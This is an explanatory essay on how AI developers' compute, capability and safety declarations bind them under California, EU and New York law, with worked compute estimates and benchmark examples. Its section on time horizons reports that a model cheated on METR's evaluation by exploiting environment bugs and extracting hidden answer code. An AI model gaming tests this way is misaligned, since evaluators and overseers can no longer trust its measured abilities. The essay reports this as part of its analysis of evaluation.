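# When AI developers are bound by the compute, capability and safety figures they declare

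## What do AI developers declare, and what would it mean to be bound by it?

Companies that build advanced AI models tell regulators how much computation went into training, publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities, report test results when they release a model, and describe their risks to investors. Here, a *declaration* is any such statement of fact, assessment or intention, whether made to regulators, investors or the public. A declaration binds a developer when the law requires it to be true, or requires the developer to act on it, and somebody has the power to enforce that requirement.

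At first, the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recorded that practice in its findings and made it compulsory for the largest firms. The European Union's AI Act added filings to a regulator, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A company may now publish on its website both a document that a state attorney general can enforce and one that the company regards as voluntary.

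### Frontier models and compute thresholds

An AI model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure. In a training run, computers expose the model to data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

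A training run's compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) it uses, which is easy to confuse with the number a processor can perform each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy roughly 53,000 such processors for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. A real run would need more processors or more time, because processors rarely sustain their rated speed.

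People in the field use "frontier model" loosely, for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. Legislators needed a more precise definition and based it on compute. California law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU threshold is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

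Legislators are worried about harm, so compute is an odd thing to regulate, but Heim and Koessler defend it mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it and calculate the total before release, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. More compute has also tended to bring more capability, and it costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. But they recommend it only as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

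The thresholds also become outdated. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which is tenfold in about twenty months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission has since described the threshold as under review. Wherever it is set, a number that the developer knows before anyone else will help determine which law applies to the developer.

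### Where declarations appear

The most formal declaration is a notice to a regulator. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notice must include the information that demonstrates this. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies such early notice on the grounds that large training runs take considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. An early notice may therefore contain a planned compute figure rather than the count that a later notice would contain.

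In a published framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates back to 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and its Frontier Compliance Framework came out in December 2025. Anthropic describes the compliance framework as its document for the California law and other regulatory requirements, and the scaling policy as voluntary. The two overlap enough that a reader could easily attribute a sentence from one to the other.

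A model report, which developers also call a system card, model card or transparency report, accompanies a particular model. Anthropic's system cards cover benchmark results, known limitations and safety tests. The company also produces a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it judges the risks low enough to continue development and deployment.

A developer also makes declarations in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed one in October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages concern risks to the investment. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledges in those pages that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic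 S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The prospectus uses defensive language because a company protects itself in such a document by admitting what could go wrong.

Announcements and blog posts are the least formal setting, and their tone can be quite different from that of formal documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident of their safety. The blogger thezvi's impression from the prospectus, described in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was instead that Anthropic would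 admit outside evaluators but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only the care Anthropic takes with its own models, but an investor who had read both could still reasonably ask what the company will do if a competitor does not wait.

The setting also determines who sees the statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. That is broadly right, but large developers in California also send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which the public cannot obtain through records requests. The European Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

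### Measurements, assessments and promises

These documents mix three kinds of declaration, sometimes in one paragraph.

The statement "We trained the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP" reports a measurement, which can be checked against the training records if the developer and reader agree on what to count. California, for example, includes later fine-tuning in the total, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

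The statement "The model does not reach our high-risk level" is an assessment, meaning that the developer has judged some evidence against a standard. That judgement depends on which tests the developer chose, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, and where the developer set the level. Two honest teams could look at the same results and disagree. The developer has usually also written the standard and can revise it.

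"We will not deploy without safeguard X" is a promise about future conduct, so it can't be false when the developer makes it unless the developer already intends to break it. Promises vary in how much they leave to the developer's judgment. An outsider can check whether safeguard X was running on the release date, but Amodei's promise to pace development lasts until the company has confidence in its systems, and outsiders can't observe when that happens.

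Some statements fall between reporting a fact and making a commitment. A developer that writes "we expect this run to use 2 × 10^26 operations" is giving a planned figure. "We test every model before release" describes current practice, but most readers will also read it as a commitment to continue.

### Three legal effects

A *duty of accuracy* forbids false or misleading declarations. The California Legislature imposed one on frontier developers, the companies that train models above the law's threshold. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Because the ban covers only statements about risk and risk management, it may not cover a bare compute figure. A duty of accuracy alone also does not control what the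 developer does next. A company that truthfully describes its present safeguards has complied, even if it removes them later.

A *duty of performance* requires a developer to do what it said it would. California imposes this duty on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must comply with the frameworks they write and publish, even where they could have chosen looser wording. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

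The remaining effect is a *change of legal status*. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU presumption applies, and the developer has to assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if it never promised to do so. The computation changes the status, and the declaration is evidence of that computation. A developer that stays silent therefore falls under the same presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that it discovers by other means. When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether the argument succeeds.

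Under one provision of the California law, the declaration itself changes a developer's legal obligations. A frontier developer may tell the state's Office of Emergency Services that it intends to meet its reporting duties by following a federal standard that the office has designated. From then on, failing to meet that standard violates state law.

A declaration can have one of these three effects without the others. The figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP changes a model's status in the EU but not in California, where the threshold is 10^26, and it creates no duty of performance in either place. The assessment that a model stays below a high-risk level can mislead, so a duty of accuracy may cover it, but it contains no promise to perform. The effect of the promise about safeguard X depends on the document it appears in. If a large developer makes the promise in a framework published to satisfy California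 law, it has a duty to perform it. A developer that meant the promise sincerely and later dropped the safeguard would be in breach without having made a false statement.

If the same sentence appears in a voluntary policy, California's law does not require the developer to do what it says. The sentence may still have to be accurate, because the law's ban on misleading statements about risk management extends beyond the documents the law requires. The law also defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so one could argue that a policy qualifies even if the company calls it voluntary.

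### Materiality and reliance

Not every wrong statement has legal consequences. A statement is *material* if it is of a kind that could affect the decision of the person or body it is addressed to. The California ban covers only "materially" false or misleading statements, and the law does not define the word.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its materiality. Suppose a developer declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure is twice that. Both figures are above the EU threshold and below the Californian one, so the error does not affect the model's legal status. Now suppose the developer declares 0.98 × 10^25 and the true figure is 1.02 × 10^25. The error is about four percent, but it hides that the EU presumption applies. An investor who wants to know what the model cost to train might consider the first error material and the second immaterial.

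*Reliance* means that a person acted because of the statement, or that the law presumes they did. Someone who bought shares without opening the prospectus may not have relied, in the ordinary sense, on a sentence in it, even a highly material one. Some legal claims require proof of reliance, some presume it, and others don't require it. Under California's penalty provision, for example, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone acted on the false statement.

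Several parties might rely on a declaration. A regulator may decide, based on a developer's notice, that a model needs no closer examination. A customer such as a hospital may choose a model because its report describes strong safeguards. Investors may price a company's shares based on what it has told them about risk. Anthropic's investors have included the general public since the Nasdaq listing reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A contracting partner, such as a cloud provider or an insurer, is in a stronger position than most because it can insist that the contract include the declaration.

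These parties have different remedies. Only the attorney general can sue for the California penalties, so a customer who relied on a false statement about a framework would have to sue under another law.

The table applies the California and EU rules to the three example sentences.

| Declaration | Duty of accuracy | Duty of performance | Change of legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** "We trained the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP" | Depends on the setting; the California ban may not cover a bare compute figure | No | Yes in the EU (above 10^25); no in California (below 10^26) |
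| **Assessment:** "The model does not reach our high-risk level" | Yes in California, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | No, unless a binding framework ties a safeguard to the level | Not by itself; in the EU a provider can argue against classification, and the Commission decides |
| **Promise:** "We will not deploy without safeguard X" | Only for what it implies about present intentions or practice | Yes in a large developer's California framework; not under that law in a voluntary policy | No; a declared intent to follow a designated federal standard is a special case in California |

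## What does a declared training compute figure mean?

A training compute figure is an estimate. To declare "We trained the model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP", a developer has to decide which computations count as training, multiply several quantities it knows with varying certainty, and round the result. Two developers with identical records could make those decisions differently and declare figures on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

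The most detailed rules for counting training compute are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Counting differently does not by itself break the law, but a developer that does so should expect to have to defend its method.

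The rules for counting training compute appear to have stayed the same since their publication on 18 July 2025. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but mentions no change in how to count compute. The July date is exactly a year after the original publication, so it may be an error.

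### What a developer has to count

The AI Act sets its threshold by the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The Commission takes this to mean all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. In an annex, it gives examples of what is included and excluded, and warns that the exclusions may change as the technology does.

| Computation | Part of the cumulative total? |
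|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model) that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training the weights (parameters) of other models that the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not be |
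| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | Need not be |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers, and other auxiliary models | Need not be |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not be |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | Need not be |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not be |

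This total is for deciding whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A developer compares this narrower total with 10^23 FLOP. Above that level, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. One model can therefore have two correct training compute figures, and a reader needs to know which one the developer has stated.

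The rule on discarded samples can change a figure considerably. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for generating all 100. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The developer keeps one trillion of them and trains another model of the same size on those. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating all the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training takes about six, so training on the kept tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would be 8 × 10^23 if the developer left out the compute used to generate the discarded tokens.

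The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is less clear. If a developer generates ten batches of data and trains on the best one, it could describe the other nine as discarded samples, which count, or as failed experiments, which don't. The Commission's reasoning favours counting them, because the developer needed all ten to find the best. But the developer decides first how to classify them, using records that outsiders don't normally see.

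Distillation leaves a larger gap, because a small model can get much of its ability from a parent model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, while its own declared figure stays low. The exclusion covers only the compute used to train the parent, so the compute used to generate private training data with the parent still counts.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws some of these lines differently. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other training runs could reuse, because such data resembles any other dataset and an auditor could hardly tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with a recital of the Act that lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They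 would count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during self-play, but only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation.

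Erben and colleagues also consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They would count only the largest component, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, although they admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. Under the Commission's rule, the developer adds up the compute used to train all the combined weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

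### The American definitions

California's threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and any other material modification by the developer. It also explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The list does not mention synthetic data generation, so a developer could argue that it may leave out that compute, which the European Commission would include.

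California's wording covers integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, which the Commission counts equally whatever their numerical precision. The difference matters for experimental designs that replace most of the usual arithmetic with simpler operations on heavily rounded numbers. For one such design, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual multiplier of six operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16. However, they get that number by dividing six by the energy saving, and using less energy is not the same as performing fewer operations. A lower count is also harder to justify under California's wording, because operations on whole numbers are included.

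New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold of 10^26. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This included models that needed little training compute of their own because they learned from a much larger model. The legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed to amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law.

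### Two ways to calculate the figure

The European Commission describes two common methods and lets developers choose between them or use another. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of processors, usually GPUs, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations one processor can perform each second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieved. If the number of processors changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At 50 percent utilisation, that gives roughly 10^23 FLOP.

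A developer knows N and L from its records, but U is harder to establish. Utilisation falls when processors wait for data from memory or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues put it at between 20 and 60 percent in language model training. A developer that guessed U instead of measuring it could be wrong by a factor of up to three. Developers also have to choose the H that matches the number format they used, because chips typically perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

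The other method starts from the design of the model. In its general form, the developer multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, meaning those that use every parameter for every token, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations and adds four.

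The formula omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The omission would matter more for a model trained almost entirely on very long texts.

The two methods often disagree by more than that. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both results and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether a model passes the threshold. Without that requirement, a developer that gets 8.5 × 10^24 by one method and 1.19 × 10^25 by the other has some freedom to choose which side of the threshold to declare. The geometric mean of those two figures is almost exactly 10^25,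 so even the recommended procedure would give a figure too close to the threshold to show clearly whether the model passes it.

### A worked case: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed enough in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for outsiders to apply both formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

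The choice of P decides which side of the EU threshold the model is on:

- Active parameters: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The active parameter count is the right one because FLOP is a count of operations performed. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a large number of subnetworks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts add no operations for that token, though they take up memory and the model uses them for other tokens.

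The Commission's annex offers the formula in which P is the total number of parameters only for dense models. For DeepSeek-V3, which is not dense, a developer has to use the general form, the number of passes times the operations in each pass, and the operations depend on the active parameters. A developer that overlooked the word "dense" would declare about eighteen times the correct figure.

The hardware figures confirm this. The GPU-hours amount to about 9.6 × 10^9 seconds of processor time. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same 16-bit peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If every chip had run at that peak throughout, the total would have been 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate from active parameters implies a utilisation of about 35 percent, well within the usual range. The estimate from total parameters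 would require about 630 percent, which is impossible.

DeepSeek, however, performed much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, for which the GPUs' peak speed is twice as high. Against that peak, utilisation falls to about 17 percent, slightly below the usual range, and the total-parameter estimate still implies an impossible utilisation of more than 300 percent. The choice of peak matters more to someone who has only the GPU-hours and must assume a utilisation. With the 16-bit peak, assuming 20 to 60 percent utilisation gives between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, all below the EU threshold. With the 8-bit peak, the upper end rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

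All these figures cover pre-training only. A declaration of cumulative compute would also have to include fine-tuning and any private synthetic data.

### What the 30 percent margin allows

A developer may estimate training compute by any method, as long as, in its best judgement, the true amount is within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training has finished. It expects the developer to document its method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

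Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the 10^25 threshold, so it would not trigger the duty to notify the Commission, but it would belong in the technical documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep and supply on request. With a 30% margin, the true value could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the figure alone does not establish which side of the threshold the model is on. The whole range would lie under the threshold only if the reported figure were below about 7.7 × 10^24, and over it only if the figure were above about 1.43 × 10^25.

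By filing 9 × 10^24, the developer has given something closer to an assessment than a guarantee that its model is below the threshold. It has committed itself to the claims that the figure is an honest estimate, that it believes any error is no more than 30 percent, and that its documentation shows how it arrived at the figure. If the records later show 1.1 × 10^25, the estimate may still have been acceptable when the developer made it.

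The developer's legal status still depends on the compute actually used, because the annex does not apply the margin to the threshold. A developer can therefore file an acceptable figure and still have a model with systemic risk. The Commission also expects a developer whose first estimate falls below the threshold to monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, so the developer would find it hard to keep relying on an early estimate once better records exist.

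In a less innocent case, a developer files 9 × 10^24 although its logs already show 1.15 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the filed figure is accurate within 30 percent, since 9 × 10^24 plus 30 percent is 1.17 × 10^25. That reading would let a developer knowingly understate the true figure by up to 23 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the margin's purpose of allowing for uncertainty, because a developer with good logs does not have the difficulty that the Commission had in mind. The developer would also struggle to describe the lower figure as its best judgement.

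For a notification, the Commission asks for a figure to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of the method. With the 30% margin, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the description often matters more than the second digit. The figure's date also matters, because the Commission treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and the total keeps growing after release. A model released at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would pass the 10^25 threshold if the provider used another 5% of compute to train it further.

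### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The argument for using training compute to predict what a model can do is based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and performance. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Compute also helps to predict average results over many tests. But the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

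Critics think this understates the problem. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. In her view, people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

Some of the evidence Erben and colleagues report supports her. Compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task, and a dangerous capability may well be an individual task. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent and added only about two percent to its original training compute. Mathematics is a narrow skill, though, and small models of this kind still seem to reason less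 flexibly across subjects than large ones, so the result doesn't show that general ability takes so little compute. Capability is also an uncertain guide to risk, since people may develop defences against a capability that was dangerous when it first appeared.

Heim and Koessler gave the usual reply, that compute serves only as a first filter. Erben and colleagues would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one catches too many older models. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk on other grounds.

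This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the closer examination can correct that mistake with some testing and paperwork. It works less well when a threshold misses a harmful model, because the Commission can designate a low-compute model only if something other than the compute figure gives it a reason to look. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers could keep making large improvements to the same base model at little additional cost. Writing in 2025, they saw no sign of this, but noted that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

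Reinforcement learning is part of the reason for their caution. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model, R1, on training after pre-training, and they consider the improvement in reasoning disproportionately large for that amount of compute. R1 started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so this share would bring the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the EU threshold. The Commission's rules count the compute for parameter updates in reinforcement learning and, most likely, the compute for answers that the model generates for private use in that training. The total therefore includes most of this compute, but a FLOP used this way may add much more to certain abilities than one used on pre-training.

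A declared training compute figure excludes inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 can improve their answers by working through more steps before they reply. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP to produce 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to produce 100,000. So a developer can improve a model's performance after filing its compute figure by letting it work longer on each answer, and the filed figure will still be correct.

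## When is a capability or safety claim precise enough to be false?

A claim about what a model can do is precise enough to be false if someone could describe a result that would contradict it. "Our model scores 90 percent" often isn't precise enough, because a score depends on the tasks, the software around the model, the effort the model may spend on each task, and the rule for what counts as success. A developer can change any of these and get a different score from the same model.

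A claim must be specific before it can be shown to be false. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 said that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. The company had also trained on puzzles from the public test set, although the reported scores came from a separate set that it had not trained on. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to change "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anthropic could correct these statements because they were specific. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the new model "a major step up", which is probably too vague to ever need correcting.

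### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on the day the model launched, reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

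The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness suitable for comparing models and the Provider Adapter harness suitable for measuring how well a model performs with its developer's own tools.

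ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness mattered more than the effort. The 99.9 percent was the best of the six Provider Adapter results, and Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort.

OpenAI announced Astra's score of 99.9 percent at launch without naming the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, then compared it with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than the thirteen times that the comparison implied. OpenAI had good reason to know that the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling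 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

"Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3" is still true, so a rule against false statements would not prohibit it. A rule against misleading statements might, if it covered capability scores and the developer had invited the wrong comparison.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon." eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it got three very different answers, depending on how it scored the model's cheating.

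| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR used "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

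None of the three rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

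METR called none of these numbers robust, but still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It based that judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer that quoted only "11.3 hours, measured by METR" would report a real result but omit METR's opinion of it.

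### What a risk level asserts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that later became the subject of a legal dispute over the framework. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it reached that level. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, Altman's claim was stronger, and it could be false even if the card's was true.

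OpenAI defined a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It tested for this with professional hacking puzzles, a set of real weaknesses in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. A model had to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing did not prove that it was High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

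This reasoning makes "we cannot rule it out" testable, because a result below the threshold on any of the three tests would have contradicted it. The outside security lab Irregular did find contrary evidence, since the model solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, but OpenAI had not made that test a requirement.

OpenAI's wording about Astra became stronger over 25 days. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. On 18 August, it described preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" that level. By 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra did.

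A model is Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. As evidence, OpenAI described how Astra escaped the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. An outsider with access could check whether those attacks work and how much the experts helped. But "many" is a matter of judgement, so a critic could accept all the facts and still disagree with OpenAI about whether the attacks cover enough systems.

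Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. The sentence combines a precaution with a denial, and both are worded as descriptions of how Anthropic treats the model. But Anthropic supports the denial with a finding about capability, that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. If outside testers found that those weaknesses had gone, Anthropic would lose its stated reason, though its conclusion might still be right. Nobody can responsibly settle the matter by having the model design a weapon, so the evidence will always come from partial tasks.

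| Wording | What the developer asserts | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model reaches the level" | The model can do what the definition describes | Skilled testers with full access repeatedly fail to reproduce the ability, or find that it depended on human help |
| "We treat it as reaching the level" | The developer applies the safeguards for that level | Records show that the developer released the model without one of them |
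| "We cannot rule it out" | The developer's evidence leaves the question open | The developer already had a result that ruled the level out by its own method |
| "The model does not reach the level" | The model lacks the ability | One reproducible demonstration of the ability |

A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability level can also be true but misleading. It is true even if the developer has already seen its model do everything in the level's definition, but a reader would think the developer was still unsure.

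A developer takes the most risk when it denies that a model has a capability, because a single demonstration can refute the denial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and states flatly that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. Of these claims, the denial needs the strongest evidence.

### Monitoring and good intentions

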